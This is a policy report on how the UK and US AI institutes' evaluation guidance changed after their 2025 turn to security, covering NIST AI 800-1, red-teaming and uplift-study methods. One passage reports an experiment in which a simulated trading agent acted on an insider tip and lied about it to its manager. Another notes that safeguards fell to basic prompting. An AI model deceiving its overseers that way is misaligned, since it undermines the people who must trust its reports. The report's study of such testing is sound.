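# Evaluation guidance from the UK and US AI institutes since their 2025 turn to security

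## The two institutes and their evaluation guidance before 2025

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a government body that tests advanced AI systems and publishes advice on how to test them. Both bodies date from November 2023, and each was originally called an "AI Safety Institute". The British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US Department of Commerce renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In this report, "evaluation guidance" means documents from the two institutes that tell others how to test an AI system or how to report the test. A report on one model's results is an evaluation, not guidance. The purpose of the guidance changed along with the names, and this report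 judges those changes against the situation at the end of 2024.

### Founding and legal position

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023 and which had an initial £100 million. In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce's research team permanent under the new name. The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's first home. (In July 2026 the government announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.)

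DSIT said the institute is not a regulator. It has no say over whether a company releases a model, and developers share models and information with it voluntarily. Leading companies had pledged priority access to the taskforce, but DSIT could promise only to seek the same for the institute that succeeded it. The voluntary approach partly worked. In *Our First Year*, the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported that it had evaluated 16 models by November 2024, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies taking part. They also reported that the government planned to give the institute a basis in statute. The Ada Lovelace Institute had already called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach in *Safety first?*, published shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024. It argued that the voluntary approach was failing to provide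 proper assurance that systems were safe.

The US institute originated in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Two days later, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that it would establish the institute through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST writes technical standards and has no regulatory powers, so the institute could not compel a developer to submit a model or follow its advice.

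The order did, however, tie a compulsory reporting duty to NIST's voluntary guidance, and the UK had no equivalent. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws. He also told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report the results of red-team tests based on those guidelines. Until the guidelines existed, companies had to report whatever red-teaming they had done on a few named dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. The duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

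### What an evaluation consists of

DSIT defined an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties, and added that it is not a pass/fail test. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described its methods in an approach to evaluations published in February 2024, and gave much more detail that October in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

Capability tests measure what a model can do in a domain of concern. The tests that take the fewest resources use a program to put hundreds of questions to the model and a second language model to mark the answers against a rubric written by experts. The UK institute tested a set of models this way on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Other capability tests are for agents, which are models that testers equip with tools and leave to work through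 many steps. The institute often tested agents with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent has to find a hidden marker in a target computer system. All capability tests face the difficulty of elicitation, which is getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers rewrite prompts, add tools or train the model further on the task, and a low score may only mean that they did too little of this.

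Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to bypass the protections that make a model refuse harmful requests. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that users broke a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting techniques. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and fairly unskilled attackers could use them.

In expert red-teaming, specialists interact directly with the model. They may probe defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal and see how far they get with the model's help. This provides more depth but less breadth than a question set, and testers usually run each scenario only once.

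Uplift studies compare people who do a task with an AI system against people who have only existing tools such as web search. Ilott and Leung likened them to randomised controlled trials. These studies come closest to measuring what governments care about, which is how much difference a model makes to a would-be attacker, but they are slow and have to use harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. In the institute's misuse research before the Bletchley summit, language models and web search mostly offered the same level of information, though a model's coaching sometimes gave an advantage over search. Models were also wrong often enough that they might leave a novice worse off.

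The UK institute arranged its methods in tiers because some took much more time and effort than others. Automated tests took a few days. If they turned up something worrying, the institute spent one or two weeks on manual work and some red-teaming, then, if needed, several weeks on full red-teaming and possibly an uplift study. The institute acknowledged that it was an open question whether a quick test reliably predicts the result of a more intensive one. This matters because a false negative in the first tier would mean that nobody runs the second.

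One reason to publish such guidance as well as results was that most testing of frontier models took place inside the companies that built them. DSIT complained in 2023 that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency, and that outsiders could not verify the results. The UK institute lacked the capacity to test every released model, published only a selection of its findings, and kept the details of its methods confidential to stop anyone from gaming the tests. Guidance can spread good methods without revealing the test questions. It also helps readers interpret a score, which means little unless they know how the model's capabilities were elicited and which humans or models it was compared with.

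### The guidance that existed at the end of 2024

The UK institute published its two texts in February and October 2024. The first sets out which models the institute would test, by what techniques and for which risks, but gives developers no instructions. The second, *Early lessons*, is closer to guidance. It explains how to build baselines, keep elicitation tasks separate from scoring tasks, and write up an experiment in advance. It also names the access an outside tester needs, including a version of the model without its safety training. Yet the institute said that it did not intend the post to provide "robust recommendations". On a strict definition, then, it had published very little evaluation guidance by the end of 2024. It had mostly given other testers software. In May it made Inspect, its program library for running evaluations, publicly available, as the UK government's *AI Safety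 Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* announced.

The American documents were more formal. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, predates both institutes. It divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) describes it as voluntary and as addressing risks to individuals, organisations and society. The Generative AI Profile, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) at NIST, applies the framework to systems that generate content such as text and images. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) explains that the profile covers risks these systems create or make worse. The profile is written for organisations in any sector.

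NIST released the final profile on 26 July 2024, the last of the 270 days that Biden had allowed. On the same day it put out the document with the most to say about testing frontier models, the first draft of NIST AI 800-1. This was the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). A dual-use foundation model, in the order's definition, is a large general-purpose model that performs highly, or could easily be modified to perform highly, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The draft has seven objectives for developers of such models:

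1. anticipate how people might misuse the model;
2. decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable;
3. prevent theft of the model;
4. measure the risk of misuse;
5. deploy the model only when that risk is under adequate control;
6. watch for misuse after release and respond to it;
7. report publicly on all of this.

The evaluation guidance itself is in the fourth objective. The US institute advised developers to begin with cheap capability tests where accurate ones would be expensive, and to move on to more expensive ones if the results were inconclusive or indicated a risk. Developers should test systems that they had reasonably optimised for the task, and state the uncertainty if a real attacker might put in more effort than they had. They should also keep test questions out of the training data and measure any overlap. The draft suggested documenting each evaluation's method in enough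 detail for someone else to reproduce it, which is rather more detail than the UK institute disclosed about its own evaluations.

The draft is stricter about red-teaming. Before claiming that an attacker is unlikely to be able to misuse a model, a developer should verify that a well-resourced red team has tried and failed to do so under realistic conditions. The team should consist of outside experts with no conflicting incentives, and its goal should be fixed beforehand. The developer should compare the team's skills, time and resources with those of the attacker in question and allow for any gap. The results should also have a time limit, since new ways around safeguards become public.

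The US institute acknowledged that the underlying science was weak. It listed seven difficulties, including the unclear link between a measured capability and actual harm, and the lack of effective techniques for judging safeguards under real-world conditions. The practices were voluntary. NIST took comments until 9 September 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). A second draft was open for comment until March 2025.

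### How wide the scope was

From the beginning, both institutes worked on national security alongside other concerns. DSIT's founding paper lists four priorities for evaluation: capabilities that help malicious actors, societal impacts, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. For loss of control, DSIT wanted tests of whether a system could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

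The UK institute also tested for bias. In one test, reported in its February 2024 approach to evaluations, it asked a language model to act as a teenager's "friend" and recommend a career. When the teenager liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested this 13% of the time and mostly recommended becoming a historian. On autonomy, the institute presented an experiment by its partner Apollo Research in which a simulated trading agent acted on an insider tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager. The institute cautioned that this was a single example and did not measure how often such behaviour would occur in practice.

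In the United States, several documents and programmes together covered the same range. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) listed mitigating algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy among the new institute's tasks. In May 2024 NIST launched ARIA, a programme for sociotechnical testing, which means testing a system together with the people who use it. AI 800-1 itself was narrow. The US institute left out bias, discrimination, hallucination and accidental harms, and referred developers to the Risk Management Framework and the Generative AI Profile for guidance on the first three.

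That last omission is odd, because the order's definition of a dual-use model includes the ability to evade human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of advanced AI, raised the point in its response to the draft, *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). MIRI welcomed the advice on misuse and noted that guidance on accidents and misalignment (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was still to come.

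## February 2025: the UK institute is renamed and its remit narrowed

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK's Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government published his speech as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* and issued a press release the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025). The four texts share much of their wording but differ on bias and on loss of control, so reading only one could easily give the wrong idea of what had changed.

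### The new scope

The UK government said the new name reflected a focus on serious AI risks "with security implications". Its examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle gave the same examples to Parliament. In Munich, he also cited the institute's own results. He said that in 2024 AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and every model the institute tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards.

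The institute was to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, on the "dual-use" scientific capabilities of advanced models, meaning those that serve legitimate research but could also help someone make a weapon. It is unclear how new this partnership was, because the speech and the press release described it in the future tense, while Kyle told Onwurah that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the laboratory. The institute later left the details of its dual-use science work out of its published research agenda, so outsiders can learn little about what the partnership involves.

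Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". DSIT had put openly released models in scope in 2023, so the new part was the attention to a model's country of origin. In the same speech Kyle mentioned the sudden arrival of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and praised US companies for taking security risks seriously. He said that the UK could not discuss the results of this testing publicly but would share them with allies, whereas the institute had earlier aimed to publish a selection of its results. He added that testing was no barrier to market access, which fits the institute's lack of regulatory powers. None of the four texts mentions the previous autumn's plan to establish the institute in law.

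Loss of control stayed in scope, although the press release does not mention it. In Munich, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. In the letter and the written statement, he cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility of risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

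### The criminal misuse team

The clearest addition was a team to study criminal misuse of AI jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The UK government named AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as one of the team's first subjects, and linked this work to a plan from earlier that month to outlaw possessing AI tools optimised for making such images. Kyle said that reports of this material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds it online, had quadrupled in a year.

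The institute gave the technical detail later in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, which named three capabilities of concern: realistic audio, video and images; planning and reasoning, especially when combined with web search; and agents that could sustain large-scale criminal activity without human oversight. The institute was also advertising for a research scientist, a research engineer and someone to lead the work, which suggests that the team was still small.

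*Our Research Agenda* describes one of the team's tests. The institute and other parts of government wrote a set of requests for technical help with crime, such as how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. Some requests were explicitly harmful, and others could have had an innocent purpose. The institute reworded and repeated the requests to make a larger set, gave them to a range of models, and had a language model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. If a model gave many substantial answers, its developer had probably not trained it well enough to refuse.

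This test measures how readily a model complies, not uplift. A model could answer every question at length and still give a fraudster no information that a web search would not. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that its tests so far measured only compliance, used only text, and gave each model a single prompt. It planned to compare models' work on longer tasks with that of people using internet search, and to have the results graded against a rubric written by experts. It also planned to test audio, images and video, for instance in impersonation scams.

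Other parts of the programme start from what criminals do. The AI Security Institute analyses anonymised, openly available usage data for signs of misuse, and has specialists play criminals in red-team exercises. It planned to extend its tests to consumer apps built on AI models, such as image editors. It reports gaps in refusal training to developers, so its results can affect a model before release. The institute later worked with the child safety organisation Thorn to publish a protocol for developers on child sexual abuse material, as *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains. It also helped to shape a law that lets authorised organisations test models for this risk.

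### Bias and freedom of speech

The UK government said in the press release that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle wrote to Onwurah in almost the same words, saying it would not focus on "issues such as" these. A natural reading of both statements is that the institute would stop doing something it had been doing.

In Munich, however, Kyle described the institute's work in the present tense. He said its staff "are not looking into freedom of speech" and "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they are scientists and not politicians. In the written statement, he said that neither freedom of speech nor "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" was central to their work, and that the new name better reflected the priorities "they have always focussed on".

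The institute had tested whether a model treats people differently by comparing the career advice it gave to teenagers from richer and poorer families. A tester can report a gap of that kind and leave others to decide whether it counts as bias, although choosing what to compare takes some judgement. Kyle's wording in Munich was therefore defensible, but it gave a poor idea of the institute's published work.

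Excluding freedom of speech seems to have removed nothing from the institute's remit, because the subject was not among the evaluation priorities that DSIT set out in 2023 or that the institute set out in February 2024. The nearest subjects were disinformation and persuasion, and the institute continued to study persuasion after it was renamed.

Kyle told Parliament that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which concerns safe and responsible adoption of AI across the economy. The Challenge was a small programme that had almost finished. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) describes a grant competition, launched in 2023, that provided just over £465,000 for new ways to address bias and discrimination in AI systems. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, had told applicants in its *Applicant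 Briefing Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023) that their projects must end by 31 March 2025, which turned out to be five weeks after Kyle's letter. A related £37,040 contract with King's College London ended on the same day, according to DSIT's *Fairness Innovation Challenge KCL* (2025).

The challenge paid other organisations to develop remedies, whereas the institute had tested advanced models itself. Kyle did not say who, if anyone, would take over those tests.

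### Whether the work changed

Kyle said in the press release that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and a fair amount of evidence supports this. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute had listed its testing targets as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and "the impacts on society". The first four carried over unchanged. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Brooksl reported an interview in which Kyle said he was changing the name to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing".

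The AI Safety Institute had also been paying less attention to bias before it was renamed. After presenting its bias tests in February 2024, it said that its next studies of societal impact would concentrate on how AI affects people's psychology and beliefs. Its account of its first year, published nine months later, does not mention bias.

Even so, bias had been part of the AI Safety Institute's work. DSIT had made it an evaluation priority and suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias. Besides the career test, the institute had repeated an academic study of image generators on newer models and found that the stereotypes persisted. Rishi Sunak, who was Prime Minister when the institute opened, had promised that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts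 ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle's claim about what the institute had "always focussed on" is hard to reconcile with this, though it is closer to the institute's work in late 2024.

Kyle dropped bias and discrimination from the institute's remit, but not the study of societal effects as a whole. In its later research agenda, the AI Security Institute named six areas of risk, none of which is about bias. One was societal resilience, which includes overreliance on AI and disruption to the labour market, and another was human influence, which includes manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots. Neither is a security subject in the ordinary sense. In its earlier test of career advice, the institute had checked whether the advice varied with a person's sex and social class. It planned to study career advice again, but this time to find out whether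 asking an AI for it helps or harms people's wellbeing.

The February 2025 changes added a criminal misuse team, which works on fraud and child sexual abuse, and an instruction to test models from any country. In February 2024 the institute had limited its misuse work to cyber offence and to chemical and biological capabilities. Most of the other changes were rewording. Weapons, cyber-attacks, safeguards and loss of control had all been evaluation priorities since 2023, when DSIT wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope". Kyle described the work under way roughly correctly but was wrong about the remit.

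There is no sign that the government withdrew any published guidance. None of the four texts mentions guidance. DSIT's founding paper and the institute's February 2024 approach to evaluations, the two documents that put bias in scope, were still on the government's website in June 2026 without a withdrawal notice. The founding paper carried only a banner dating it to the Sunak government, and the 2024 approach had no note that Kyle had partly overruled its priorities. The institute also kept older material on its own site, including a 2024 AI Safety Institute report that announced plans for a San Francisco office. All this is limited evidence of continuity, because there was very little guidance to withdraw.

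### How outsiders read the change

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, made the fullest objection to the removal of bias from the remit. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes his statement at length. Birtwistle accepted that national security was an essential duty and that fast action on crime was laudable. But he argued that the narrower approach could leave a range of harms unaddressed, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address them.

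Ten days later, in a letter to Onwurah, Kyle in effect replied to Birtwistle that there was a plan and that other parts of his department were carrying it out. Birtwistle had the stronger argument, given how little was left of the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Kyle also wrote that the change brought the institute into line with public expectations, while Birtwistle called it out of step with what the public wanted. Neither offered evidence. Both cited the International AI Safety Report, Kyle to keep loss of control on the agenda and Birtwistle for its finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and cause concrete harm.

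Some readers thought the institute would now look only at misuse. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, from the US advocacy group the Center for AI Policy, compared an exclusive focus on misuse to ignoring an aeroplane's safety and worrying only about the pilot. The analogy is good, but it does not fit what Kyle said in Munich about losing control of AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* went further and described an institute dedicated to countering cyber threats, which leaves out even the work on chemical and biological weapons. The magazine more plausibly connected the renaming to the Paris AI summit earlier that week, where the UK and the US had refused to sign a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI. In his interview, Kyle said the declaration had not dealt with his national security concerns.

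Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry, argued that the partnership with the defence laboratory signalled a government turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security (Khlaaf, 2025). She wrote that such models bring their own dangers because they have cyber vulnerabilities and an adversary could extract sensitive data from their training. She welcomed the possibility that the UK institute might investigate these dangers, but warned against superficial testing that would clear the systems for use before they were ready. She also argued that proper evaluation had to be insulated from industry partnerships.

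The published description of the partnership does not go as far as Khlaaf's reading. The laboratory's stated role was to help assess models' potentially dangerous scientific capabilities, and Kyle said nothing about approving models for military use. Khlaaf's point about independence is harder to answer. In the same press release, the UK government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would continue to work closely with the institute on evaluating AI. A different government unit made the agreement, but the government was now courting Anthropic as a supplier while also testing its models, and the testing still depended on Anthropic's consent.

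MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) instead described a broader remit, extending beyond the more existential risks to fraud and child sexual abuse. That is accurate about crime and compatible with Birtwistle's complaint about bias. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, objected to the whole emphasis on risk. In its *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti, its head of digital policy, said the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology.

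## January to June 2025: the US institute becomes CAISI

The US institute's change into CAISI took about four and a half months, from President Trump's first day in office to a statement by his Commerce Secretary on 3 June 2025. For the first two of those months, the institute's main evaluation guidance, NIST AI 800-1, was open for public comment. NIST has apparently taken no official step on it since.

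### The end of Executive Order 14110

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This ended developers' duty to report red-team results, the one legal obligation tied to NIST's red-teaming guidelines. The institute remained in place because the Department of Commerce had set it up inside NIST and could keep, rename or close it.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. He gave them 180 days to write an action plan. NIST had listed the first draft of AI 800-1 among its responses to the old order's instruction on red-teaming, so the review covered that draft.

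The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. On 20 February, Fortune (2025) reported that layoffs at NIST threatened the institute, and suggested that gutting it might suit the administration's approach. Vice President JD Vance had just called at the Paris summit for less AI regulation. The institute survived the layoffs, and the Commerce Secretary renamed it CAISI in June.

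### The second draft of NIST AI 800-1

The institute had released its second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January, five days before the inauguration. More than 70 experts had commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The guidelines remained voluntary and kept their seven objectives, but the institute reworded each one and increased the number of appendices from two to five.

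The U.S. AI Safety Institute listed practices under each objective, with recommendations for carrying them out and examples of records that would show a developer had done so.

| Objective in the first draft | Objective in the second draft | Practices in the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk | Forecast capabilities from similar models; describe who might misuse the model and how; estimate likelihood and impact |
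| 2. Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Plan to manage misuse risk | Match expected capabilities to mitigations; plan resources and timelines |
| 3. Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | Estimate the risk from theft or intrusion; maintain security to match |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments | Test capabilities; red-team the safeguards |
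| 5. Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Add safeguards in proportion to the risk; assess the risk that remains; change or delay the release if necessary |
| 6. Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor and respond to misuse | Watch for misuse; prepare for incidents; open reporting channels; protect outside researchers from legal action; pay bounties for flaws |
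| 7. Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose misuse risk management practices | Publish transparency reports; share practices with other companies; report incidents |

The process starts before training, when a developer forecasts what the new model will be able to do by looking at "proxy models", which are models already in use with similar capabilities. The developer then writes threat profiles. Each profile names an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks a model could help with, and the resulting harm. One capability can need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a foreign government would use automated vulnerability discovery in different ways.

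For each profile, the developer estimates the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds beyond what the attacker could already do with other tools. The developer then tests the model and its safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The institute suggested leaving a "margin of safety", since attackers keep learning how to misuse a model after its release. It advised developers not to rely on a safeguard without evidence that it works. It also advised them to build a model that would be dangerous if stolen only once they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and to adjust or halt the work if that risk rises. The last mitigation on the institute's list is to delay development when no practical safeguard is sufficient.

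NIST named five main improvements in the second draft. The institute added an appendix on measurement and a pair on particular dangers, one for chemical and biological misuse and one for cyber misuse. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, adapted the advice for developers of open models, and added suggestions for other companies in the supply chain. For example, cloud providers could help protect model weights (the numbers that define a trained model), and app stores could set terms of service that reduce misuse.

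Some of the advice had become weaker, which NIST did not mention. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to set a risk threshold for each threat profile and document the levels they considered unacceptable. In the second draft, it told them to match expected capabilities to mitigations and consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". Developers would still record how they chose their mitigations, but outsiders would no longer have a stated limit to hold them to.

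The advice on red-teaming changed in a similar way. Originally, the institute wanted a team of outside experts to try to misuse a model, and fail, before a developer claimed that misuse was unlikely. In the second draft, independence from the developer is one of several factors to consider when choosing the team. Other parts of the advice are still demanding. If the team works on a harmless substitute task, that task must be at least as easy as the real one, because otherwise the team's failure would not show that the real task is hard. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. If the team has less time or expertise than an attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it more access or dividing the task into parts.

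Some of these changes suited industry. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, had asked the institute to label practices as "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking, and had complained that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike. The institute did not add these labels to individual practices, but it did add a note that some objectives might be difficult to achieve fully with current science. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The second draft also pleased people more worried about the risks. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) commended NIST's leadership and welcomed the expanded advice for the supply chain.

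### What the second draft says about measurement

The new appendix on measurement is the most useful part of the document for someone designing an evaluation. The institute classified tests in five ways:

- by setting, from written questions through computer environments to a physical laboratory;
- by grading, using an answer key, an expert with a rubric, or the model's measurable effect on its environment;
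- by whether the model works alone or assists a person;
- by whether the score means something in itself or only in comparison with another model or a human;
- by how closely the test resembles the misuse in question.

The last of these largely determines what a result can prove. An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system is close to what a criminal would do, so success is direct evidence of danger. If the real task is too dangerous, testers can use a safe substitute, such as making a harmless biological agent with properties similar to those of a weapon. They can also test one difficult step of a longer process. A model that fails a necessary step will probably fail the whole process, but one that succeeds may still fail at other steps. A test much easier than the misuse is informative only when the model fails it. For example, a model that cannot find a security flaw in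 a few lines of code is unlikely to find one in a large program.

This kind of reassurance is no longer available for much of biology and chemistry. In its appendix on those subjects, the institute noted that leading models often matched human experts on the easier tests, so those tests ruled out very little. Developers of such models needed harder and more expensive tests.

The US institute described four types of evaluation: automated benchmarks, expert assessments, uplift studies and assistant tasks. The first three correspond to methods the UK institute had already described. In assistant tasks, testers ask a model for something an attacker might want, such as a laboratory protocol, and graders judge whether the answer would work. The US institute considered uplift studies generally more reliable than expert opinion as evidence of real-world capability. Some uplift studies involve only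 computer work, some cover an attack from idea to release without any physical steps, and the most expensive take place in a laboratory.

The advice on designing uplift studies is detailed:

- Recruit enough participants to rule out an effect large enough to worry about. A small study that finds no difference may simply have missed it.
- Match participants' expertise to that of the attacker in the threat profile, and test their skills at the start instead of asking them to rate themselves.
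- Give them time to get used to the model, and stop the groups from sharing information.
- Measure speed and confidence as well as success.
- Allow the time an attacker would have, or reduce the task in proportion.
- Look closely at the best performers, since a few people may gain a lot even when the average gain is modest.

CAISSI returned to the subject in a separate draft in autumn 2026.

The institute suggested choosing which scenarios deserve such expensive tests by weighing the severity of the harm, the difference the model makes, and the likelihood that it will help an attacker past a particular barrier. Barriers can be technical, such as a lack of laboratory experience; operational, such as getting equipment; or motivational, such as the belief that an attack would be too difficult. A model can suggest different materials or make the project look more manageable, though it cannot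 supply a laboratory.

Developers who cannot afford laboratory studies could compare their model with one that others have already studied. This is sensible, but the institute's example is flawed. In it, model A had provided "sufficient uplift" for making a virus, and a developer judged model B's risk manageable because B scored significantly lower on questions about laboratory work. But B could be less helpful than A and still be dangerous. The comparison would be reassuring if A had provided little uplift.

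### No final version

NIST kept the comment period open until 15 March 2025, well after the revocation, and organisations continued to comment on the draft. *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, is dated 14 March.

There is no sign that NIST then finalised, replaced or withdrew the document. Its last official publication on the subject was the second draft of 15 January 2025, although it edited the announcement on 4 February. In March 2026 the web page for the institute's guidance, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), still carried the institute's old name and invited comments by a deadline that had passed twelve months before. NIST's news list has later items on CAISI's work with American developers and its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, but none on a third draft.

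A list of current drafts from NIST (2026), dated 2 March 2026, includes AI 800-1, which suggests that NIST had not formally withdrawn it. The list is poor evidence that anyone was still working on the document, because it includes both the second version and the first version it superseded, along with unrelated drafts from as far back as 2019. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI asked for comments on the next document in the series, AI 800-2. AI 800-2 did not replace AI 800-1, because it deals with one type of test and not with managing misuse risk.

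AI 800-1 is therefore paused. The change of government is probably the reason, but the institute could still have finished the document after Biden's order was revoked. For the second draft, it had also cited the National AI Initiative Act, a statute that a president cannot revoke, and an October 2024 national security memorandum that told it to issue guidance on testing dual-use models. The new administration could have issued a final version under the Act, with a new definition of "dual-use foundation model" if it disliked the one from Biden's order. The review that Trump ordered in January gave officials a reason to leave it unfinished.

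Developers can still read and follow the second draft, which was always voluntary. It contains the institute's most detailed advice on red-teaming and uplift studies, but readers cannot tell whether the government still endorses it.

### New terms for the consortium

In March 2025 NIST changed the terms for members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, the outside organisations that work with the institute on research and guidance. In the new agreement, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". WIRED reported the change in an article that EMEA Tribune reposted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*.

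NIST also removed references to developing tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin, and labelling synthetic content. WIRED took this as a sign of less interest in misinformation and deepfakes.

The phrase about ideology came from the White House. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, noted its resemblance to Trump's January order, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". She objected, as her title indicates, that bias is a matter of science, not ideology.

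NIST's new terms kept bias as a subject but changed which kind mattered, whereas Kyle had said the month before that the UK institute would not focus on bias at all. Testing whether a model's answers lean towards one political party is as much a study of bias as testing whether it gives poorer teenagers worse career advice. The political test also requires the tester to decide what a neutral answer would be, which is the sort of judgement Kyle wanted his scientists to avoid.

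Changing the agreement, which was not itself evaluation guidance, did not alter any published document. NIST's Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile still covered fairness. But consortium members help write NIST's guidance, so the skills NIST asks for could affect what it publishes later. MLex's *US NIST renames AI consortium and seeks new members* reports that NIST also dropped "safety" from the consortium's name in 2026.

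### Lutnick's statement of 3 June

Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced the institute's new name and tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The department said he planned to "reform" the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would remain part of NIST. Lutnick complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators.

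This is a strange description of the institute's work, because the institute had no power to regulate anyone and its guidelines were voluntary drafts. The closest thing to a regulation was the reporting requirement in Biden's order, which Trump had revoked more than four months earlier.

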